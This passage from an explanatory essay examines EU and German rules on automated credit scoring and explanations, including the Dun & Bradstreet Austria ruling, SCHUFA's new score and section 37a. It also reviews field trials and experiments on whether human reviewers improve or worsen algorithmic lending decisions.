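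A useful remedy therefore requires the agency to check the data and explain the score, and the lender to reconsider the refusal. Article 22 alone does not assign these duties this way. It gives the person a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", the company responsible for the automated decision. After the SCHUFA judgment, that may be only the agency. Two sets of rules that took effect in November 2026 place the duty to reconsider more clearly on the lender.

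### An explanation for a ten-euro phone contract

The CJEU considered explanations of automated credit decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness too low. When she asked for an explanation, the agency replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit.

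An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this did not explain the result. The agency provided nothing further, and the Vienna authority enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already done enough. When CK challenged that decision, another Vienna court appointed an expert, who said CK needed at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the year around her own, so she could check that this information was true.

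The CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision works and why it produced its result, but the explanation it described differs from the expert's. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this standard. An agency cannot avoid giving an explanation by saying that its method is too complicated.

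The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how much the result would have changed with different data. The applicant at 0.891 illustrates this.

| What the agency sends (invented) | Whether it is likely to be enough |
|---|---|
| "We gave your data equal weight." | No, because she cannot tell how the data led to her score |
| The logistic formula and all its weights | No, because most people could not follow it |
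| A printout of every step in the calculation | No, because it is neither concise nor easy to understand |
| "We used your credit history, card use and late payments. If you had used 30 per cent of your credit limit instead of 40, your score would have been 0.905." | Possibly |

The last explanation gives her more information than a US notice, but she still can't learn from it that 0.905 would have been enough. The lender chose the cutoff of 0.90 and the agency may not know it, so she also needs information from the lender.

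A short explanation can also be wrong or flattering to the agency. CK had reason to worry about this, because the score she received showed good credit while the assessment sent to the phone company apparently showed the opposite. The CJEU held that she could demand the actual assessment and an explanation of the difference. But an applicant who has only a summary cannot ask an expert to recalculate her score, because that requires the formula. The judgment does not stop an agency from sending both the summary and the formula.

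Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected its method. The CJEU ruled that a credit agency must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also precluded an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would expose a business secret. The procedure resembles the regulator access that Citron and Pasquale wanted in the United States.

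It should work well when an authority checks the material against the explanation. But the applicant has to start a case and wait. CK won her first court ruling in October 2019, the CJEU's answer came more than five years later, and the Vienna court still had to apply it. Few people would go through this for a phone contract, so most will depend on what agencies explain without a lawsuit.

### A score people can calculate themselves

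SCHUFA has become much more open since OQ's complaint. In March 2026 it introduced a new score, which ranges from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria. Earlier scores used around 100 criteria, according to *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026). PwC Legal writes that SCHUFA has published how much each criterion affects the score and in which direction, so people can in principle reproduce their own score. For example, a long credit history generally raises it.

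The score is a sum of points, so it is easy to explain with the kind of comparison the CJEU suggested. If an older bank account were worth 40 more points than a new one (an invented figure), a person with a new account could see that an older one would have raised her score by 40 points, without asking for SCHUFA's software.

In a June report, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv, 2026) collected complaints about the change. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, and some of them saw their rating drop from "excellent" or "very good" to "good" or even "sufficient", although their finances and payment behaviour had not changed. One person in Bavaria called the change neither transparent nor justified.

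These complaints show that a points table can explain how a score came about without convincing people that it is fair. They are weaker evidence that the new score is worse, because any new model ranks some people lower than the old one did, and those who moved up have little reason to write to a consumer organisation. Testing whether it is worse would require comparing how well the old and new scores predicted which borrowers later failed to pay.

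A more serious problem is that lenders may use a different score from the one a consumer can see. SCHUFA says its new score is the first to show individuals and companies the same number. But SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that only about 25 per cent of the companies that had used its older industry scores had switched, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. SCHUFA expected 50 per cent of the companies, including 25 of the 100 largest, to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before switching.

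In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA offers other models besides the new one, some of them more complex. Hesse mentions a separate mortgage score. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) calls these scores "invisible". Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can get additional credit data on request and that SCHUFA rejects the criticism about transparency.

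There may be a good reason for a separate mortgage score, since a 30-year loan and a mail-order purchase carry different risks. But a consumer who works out her twelve-criteria score before applying for a mortgage could be in a similar position to CK, with an accurate explanation of a number the lender does not use.

### Germany permits scoring on new terms

After the 2023 judgment, SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions to Article 22 wherever lenders relied strongly on its scores. The exception for contracts was a poor fit, because an applicant's contract would be with the bank, not SCHUFA. Explicit consent was also difficult, since people could refuse or withdraw it. The remaining exception was for decisions authorised by national law, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's law was good enough because it regulated only the use of scores, not their creation. The CJEU left that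 court to decide, and warned that SCHUFA would be breaking Article 22's prohibition if the law was invalid.

The cabinet approved a new draft in February 2024, according to SCHUFA's Lobbyregister entry, *Umsetzung der Transparenzanforderungen gewährleisten* (2024). Parliament passed a scoring rule on 17 April 2026 as part of the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). The new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act removes the right to avoid a solely automated decision when companies create or use scores to decide on contracts and meet the section's conditions.

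| Subject | What section 37a requires |
|---|---|
| Data that scores may not use | Sensitive data such as health and ethnic origin; age, sex and name; data from social networks; money going in and out of bank accounts; addresses |
| Unpaid debts | An agency may count a debt only under certain conditions, for example if a court has confirmed it, or if the debtor did not dispute it after a warning and two written reminders |
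| Explanation on request | The data and criteria used, the weights of the most influential criteria, how informative the particular score is, and who received it |
| Human review | The right to contest a decision based on a score, state one's view and get a decision from a person |

The rule covers companies that use scores as well as those that create them. Its last provision refers to decisions *based on* scores, which suggests that the bank, landlord or phone company that refused the contract must carry out the review. Those companies are the right ones to do it because they can change the result. Whoever created the score has the duty to explain it, regardless of how strongly anyone relied on it. A borrower who asks for an explanation under section 37a therefore should not have to prove strong reliance on the score, as the Federal Court of Justice still required in October for requests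 under the GDPR. The duty should also cover SCHUFA's mortgage score.

The list of banned data will probably help some people and hurt others. The ban on addresses stops an agency from lowering someone's score because her neighbours didn't pay. Massachusetts similarly stopped Earnest from using the default rates of an applicant's college. But the ban on bank account data also excludes rent payments like those that helped Dana, the invented American home buyer. A German lender could still read her statements but apparently could not use those payments to calculate a score.

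Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, objected to both bans while parliament was considering the bill. It said they would endanger established methods of fraud prevention and work against consumers' interests. Its members would bear the costs of the bans, but its claim about consumers is plausible for people like Dana. Bitkom also doubted that the rule would create the intended legal certainty. A court could still question whether section 37a meets the CJEU's requirement that a national law on scoring also respect the rest of the GDPR.

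The data protection authorities of Germany's states supervise the agencies. In *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026), an answer to questions from members of parliament, the federal government said it had no findings on how many credit files contain wrong or unlawful entries. It is funding a study of a "Fair Open Credit Scoring" system. The study is due to run until the end of 2026 and compares Germany with European countries where public bodies manage credit scoring.

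### Duties for lenders across the EU

The same German act implements the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to Parlament Österreich's summary of the Austrian bill. Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but the directive gives a borrower the right to human intervention if her credit check *involves* such processing. An applicant at the second invented lender, where an employee almost always follows the score, therefore has this right without having to show how much the score mattered, which was the hardest question in the SCHUFA case.

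Under the German version, printed in the official law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the borrower can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the credit check, including the logic and risks of the automated part and its effect on the decision. She can state her own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about these rights. If the lender refuses her because of information from a credit agency, it must also tell her what the agency reported, which database the information came from and the categories of data considered.

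Unlike a US notice, this one doesn't have to give the main reasons for the refusal, but the borrower can ask for an explanation and a review. The lender doesn't have to change its decision after the review, and the review's value depends on whether employees are willing to overrule the software. The right to an explanation and review covers only general consumer loans. German mortgage applicants have to rely on section 37a for a decision by a person, although a lender must still tell them if it used automated processing to refuse them.

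| Rule | Who has the main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The company that makes the automated decision, including some credit agencies | In force, with changes proposed |
| Section 37a in Germany | Companies that create or use scores | In force since 20 November 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Lenders | National rules apply from 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, credit scoring | Developers of credit-scoring AI and the lenders that use it | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |

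Under the AI Act, AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores are high-risk, unless they are used to detect fraud. Developers will have to manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Lenders will have to assign that oversight to trained staff with the authority to intervene. Meeting these duties could reveal errors that no applicant would notice in her own file. Because the duties have been postponed, borrowers have mostly individual remedies until the end of 2027. Even then, a simple points table like SCHUFA's new score may fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system, while the more complex models used alongside it are more likely to be covered.

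In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to let companies use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would settle a common dispute over the word "necessary" in lenders' favour. A bank can almost always have an employee assess a loan, so a strict reading of the word would leave the exception with little use. Borrowers would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result. The change would help SCHUFA less, because it would still have no contract with the applicant and would still need a law such as section 37a. The United Kingdom has already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can get information, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps stricter limits mainly for sensitive data.

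## What happens when people review, overrule or replace the machine

European borrowers can now ask a person to reconsider many automated refusals. That right is useful only if reviewers catch the software's mistakes, and several lenders have let researchers test whether they do. The results differ, partly because people had a different job in each trial. For example, one car lender compared its underwriters with the software, while a credit-scoring company let its customers adjust its recommendations.

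### Car loans with and without an underwriter

In 2013, one of the ten largest US car lenders introduced software that could decide on loans without an underwriter. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships in 40 states. The lender sent each application at random, with equal probability, to the software or a human underwriter, and made about 140,000 loans.

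The underwriters' loans earned a 26.4 per cent profit, and the software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. The software's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a 6.8 per cent reduction, which implies that roughly 23.5 per cent of the underwriters' loans defaulted. But the software charged an average of 0.44 percentage points more interest, which probably explains part of the extra profit. On a $20,000 loan, the extra interest would cost the borrower about $88 in the first year.

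The underwriters did worst where they had a reason to bend the rules. High-risk borrowers needed an exception, and paid a higher rate, to borrow more than 125 per cent of the car's value, or $25,000 on a $20,000 car. Lenders competed for these loans, so an underwriter who wanted to win business could offer a risky borrower a good price just below that limit. The loans that underwriters approved there were riskier and cheaper than the software's. After three years, the default rate on the software's loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points, or 38 per cent, lower than on the underwriters' loans.

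The software's advantage over people was larger in complicated cases, which people often cite to defend human judgment. The journal version of *Rise of the Machines* adds that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans.

The trial is strong evidence about replacing underwriters with software, because the lender assigned a very large number of applications at random. It is weaker evidence about human review, because the underwriters weren't checking the software's decisions and the trial cannot show whether doing so would have improved them. It also cannot show whether the underwriters or the software wrongly refused more people, since the lender saw repayments only on the loans it made.

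### Suppliers who could adjust the score

Businesses often lend to their customers by delivering goods and letting them pay later. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a trial with 428 such suppliers. All used Credit2B, a company whose neural network scores each business customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit. On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, and told them to use it to reflect their "expertise and private information".

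Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations than suppliers without it. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payments to them fell by 13 per cent more than late payments to suppliers without the slider, and they sent fewer debts to collection agencies.

The gain from adjusting the limits came from private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. Adjustments made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms with social media accounts. This makes sense if a supplier has information about an obscure customer that Credit2B lacks, such as one customer's message to a supplier, "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys".

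Adjustments made repayment worse when several suppliers were competing for the same customer. But suppliers with the slider also saw their orders grow much more, so they may have knowingly accepted some late payments to win sales. People can override a model to pursue a goal other than the one the model was built for, so a drop in repayment does not always mean they misjudged the risk.

Two months is a short time to judge credit, and Costello and colleagues did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Costello also served on Credit2B's advisory board. Suppliers without the slider already had some freedom to depart from the recommendations, so the trial compared more discretion with less. It is still a fairer test of human judgment than the car-loan trial, because people could combine what they knew with the model's predictions.

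### A score for the loan committee

At BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses, people made the lending decisions and a score was added to the process. A loan officer gathered facts in the field, such as by counting a restaurant's lunchtime customers, and took the application to a committee with the branch manager and one or two specialists. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran a four-month trial in eight branches. A research assistant randomly assigned each of 1,421 applications to one of three groups as it came up for discussion.

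| Group | Applications | Applications the committee left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 335 | 11% |
| Score shown at the start | 563 | 7% |
| Score shown after a provisional decision | 523 | 5% |

An undecided application creates more work because it goes to a regional manager or back to the loan officer for more research. After adjusting for differences between the applications, Paravisini and Schoar estimated that scores cut the share of undecided cases by more than 40 per cent. With scores, committees also spent about 45 seconds longer on each application than the usual 4.7 minutes.

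About three-quarters of the improvement in the last group came before the committee had seen the score, when its members knew only that one was coming. The score used only information already in the file. People apparently made better use of what they knew when they expected something to check it against. A lender that shows reviewers the model's answer first may lose some of this benefit, though the trial found no significant difference between the two groups that got scores.

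It is less clear whether the loans themselves got better. Default rates did not differ significantly between the three groups. When Paravisini and Schoar compared the eight branches with eight similar ones, defaults were 1.2 points lower during the trial, but the result was significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. The committees refused almost nobody, because loan officers had already turned away weak applicants, so the trial provides little evidence about wrongful refusals.

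### How good an override has to be

The invented lender from the first section can illustrate what a reviewer has to achieve. Its cutoff is 0.90, and a default costs it nine times what a repaid loan earns. Suppose a reviewer reads the files of the 200 applicants who scored between 0.85 and 0.90, of whom 175 would repay, and approves 80.

| How the reviewer chooses (invented) | Repay | Default | Gain or loss |
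|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 70 | 10 | −20 |
| Slightly better than chance | 72 | 8 | 0 |
| With useful facts the model lacks | 77 | 3 | +50 |

To break even, a reviewer who overrides the model needs to find a group of applicants in which 90 per cent repay instead of 87.5 per cent. A few phone calls might tell her enough to do that. She would need to know far more to reach 90 per cent among applicants whom the model gives a 60 per cent chance of repaying. Overrides are therefore most likely to be profitable when they are few and close to the cutoff.

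In a trial reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), people evaluated loan applications together with an algorithm. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together did better than either alone. Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a small number of corrections. Evaluators did best when they noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. Seeing the reasons barely changed how often people disagreed with the algorithm, but it helped them disagree in the right cases. They wrongly refused fewer borrowers without approving significantly more who defaulted. Too much disagreement made the results worse.

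Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a similar experiment at an Asian microloan company. Some evaluators saw 12 facts about each applicant and others about 70, including alcohol purchases and trips to shopping centres, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Better together* (2025).

| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| People, before the company used AI | 12.8% |
| People with about 70 facts | 10.6% |
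| AI alone with the same facts | 5.2% |
| People with the same facts and the AI's explained recommendation | 3.1% |

The AI had treated online gaming as a strong sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men, and the evaluators reduced this bias. The drop in defaults from 5.2 to 3.1 per cent is impressive but hard to interpret alone, because any lender can reduce defaults by approving fewer people. The finding on wrongful refusals in *The Power of Disagreement* partly answers this concern. But the two papers share two authors and vary the same two conditions, so they do not confirm each other fully independently.

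Human review can work against borrowers, who tend to think of it as an appeal, because a reviewer who looks for new facts can find unfavourable ones. *Second Opinions*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, uses data from the online lender LendingClub, where staff verify randomly selected borrowers. Among borrowers with identical visible credit profiles, those whom staff checked paid significantly higher interest rates. The increases predicted default better than the AI's estimate alone, so the staff had noticed real risks, although they may also have raised rates out of caution.

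### Overseeing a model that discriminates

Lawmakers want human reviewers to stop discrimination as well as improve predictions. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do, in an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

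The researchers first recruited 528 people as applicants. In the lending version, each applicant received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to pay back. The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, knowing that their own pay depended on how a chosen applicant had behaved. The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work with no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They warned those assigned the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

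| Help from AI | Professionals | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | They favoured women and Germans |
| Fair | 474 | The preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias did not shrink |
| Generic | 477 | They discriminated against women and Italians |

The professionals were about as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, despite the warning, but they did not follow either closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to follow advice algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, in which people accept a machine's advice without question.

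A model can therefore spread discrimination even through reviewers who often ignore its advice. A slight push in the same direction over thousands of choices is enough to change who gets loans. The reviewers may not notice, because each choice between two similar applicants looks reasonable.

The professionals were paid a few euros to judge strangers from six facts, and they could not call an applicant or ask a colleague. Loan officers at work might take more care, but they also answer to an employer. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, regular checks on the results, and data that show reviewers their own biases. Earnest's unguided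 overrides suggest that lenders need all three.

### Deference and its opposite

Reviewers may do worse as the software improves. In an experiment with recruiters, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that people are more likely to put in less effort when a machine's advice is very good. If a model is wrong in one case out of 200 and a reviewer reads 50 files a day, she will encounter an error about once every four days, and the correct results in between will lead her to trust the model.

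Other experts hardly respond to the machine. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised field experiment in college admissions, in which experts' decisions stayed largely the same when the prediction came from a different but equally good model. This protects applicants from arbitrary changes in the model, but experts who pay little attention to a prediction will also gain little from a good one.

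Deference to the software is a real risk but not inevitable, so a lender or public agency cannot assume either that its reviewers rubber-stamp the software's decisions or that they don't. Reviewers may not learn to distrust a bad system by using it. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The same article mentions child welfare staff who did correct erroneous advice.

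### Facebook dismisses its editors

The best-known case of a platform replacing people with software is Facebook's Trending Topics, a list of popular news subjects that journalists had curated since 2014. In 2016, Gizmodo reported that the curators had suppressed conservative topics (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2016). On 26 August, Facebook announced that an algorithm would choose the topics instead. It laid off 19 curators and seven copyeditors, according to Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously*.

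Two days later, the list featured a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. The story stayed up until early Monday. In October, Fortune (2016) reported that The Washington Post had begun recording the trending topics every hour and that the new system was not keeping out fake stories. The list had also promoted a claim from a hoax site that "controlled explosions" brought down the World Trade Center.

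Facebook still had people screening the topics when the software failed. Their job was to remove subjects that were not news, such as #lunch, which people discuss every day at lunchtime (Fortune, 2016). The false Kelly story got past these editors, who Facebook said had mistaken it for a real one, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder*.

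Facebook had also stopped relying on a list of trusted outlets. IFLScience cites a Guardian report that neither of the sites behind the Kelly story would have been on that list, so a rule that people had written in advance might have stopped the story without anyone reading it. The case therefore suggests that Facebook removed several safeguards at once and gave the remaining staff a job they were not equipped for. It is poor evidence that individual judgment beats software. It also doesn't settle whether the curators had been biased, and there is no hourly record from their time to compare with the Post's.

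### Twenty billion placements a day

Staff could check Trending Topics because the list was short, but a personalised feed is different for every user. Participants in Facebook's 2020 trial on like-minded sources saw roughly 270 posts a day. A platform with 100 million daily users who each saw only 200 posts would make 20 billion placements a day. At ten seconds each, a reviewer could check 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so the platform would need about 7 million reviewers every day.

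A reviewer might need only ten seconds to see that a post breaks a rule. Judging whether the post deserved its place in the feed would require knowing what the user likes and comparing the post with the other candidates (Facebook's system keeps about 500), while the user waited.

Lending involves far fewer decisions than social media feeds. At five minutes per file, reading all 2 million car-loan applications would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 people.

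A platform's staff set policy and also rate samples of posts, from which they can estimate how often the feed places harmful ones. If 1 per cent of placements are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will usually give an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate. The estimate is almost as precise for a feed that makes 20 billion placements as for one that makes a million.

But a sample can miss rare harms. A fault that affects one placement in a million would probably not appear among the 10,000, yet it would occur 20,000 times a day. Raters who see single posts will also miss harm that builds up over a sequence, such as the runs of dieting videos on TikTok. They need to review a sample of whole sessions to find such harm.

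Staff can also examine individual cases when someone appeals the removal of a post. The two sides can then argue about whether the post broke a rule, which isn't in question when the ranking places a post 300th.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2021), who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. His published paper surveys 41 policies that prescribe it, according to barnoldlaw's *Algorithmics* (2022). Green argues that the evidence is against the policies' assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If he is right, a government can adopt a flawed system because a person is nominally in charge, the public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

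In a trial at a large European savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025) gave customers investment advice either from AI alone or from AI with a human banker who had the final say. With a banker involved, the advice was no worse and customers were more likely to follow it, especially when the decision was risky. They ended up better off because the advice was good. If a banker's involvement also makes people trust bad advice more, Green's worry is justified.

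Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval. This procedure suits public agencies better than banks, but a financial regulator could demand the same evidence from a lender that relies on human review.

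Some reviewers improve decisions, as the suppliers with the slider did, so people can sometimes oversee an algorithm. This is consistent with Green's main point that an agency should have evidence for the particular form of oversight it proposes. A successful trial provides that evidence. A rule that only requires "a human in the loop" could describe both the suppliers and the professionals who passed on the generic AI's bias.

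### When review works

The suppliers had information that the model lacked, which seems to be the most important condition. Similarly, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information did. In small-business lending, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers added more profit to an AI's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, meaning facts that are hard to put in a database, such as why a firm had a bad month. That study did not assign cases at random. An employee who sees only the model's inputs can still catch an inconsistency, as in Wang and colleagues' trial, but has less to contribute.

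Information helps only if the reviewer wants to use it for the right purpose. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less value when their interests conflicted with the lender's, which fits the car underwriters' behaviour near the 125 per cent line. The lender's interests also differ from the borrower's. If a bank blames staff for every default but never for a lost customer, its reviewers will have good reason to confirm refusals.

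The time available for review also matters. In an interview summarised in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green said that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. No standard number of minutes makes a review meaningful, since the Colombian committees took less than six, though they had a loan officer in the room who had visited the business.

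Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. Credit2B's slider made it easier for suppliers to depart from the recommendation, and the suppliers' results improved. Freddie Mac's rules for manual underwriting give mortgage underwriters much less freedom to disagree with the software. TechDispatch (2025) lists other mistaken assumptions organisations make about overseers, including that they know what to do and can do it.

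Even when a reviewer meets all these conditions, the lender has to look for disparate impact in the combined results of its model and staff. It can learn whether review improves those results by choosing at random which cases get a human check, as LendingClub did. To measure wrongful refusals, it would also have to approve a small random share of applicants just below the cutoff and see how many repay.
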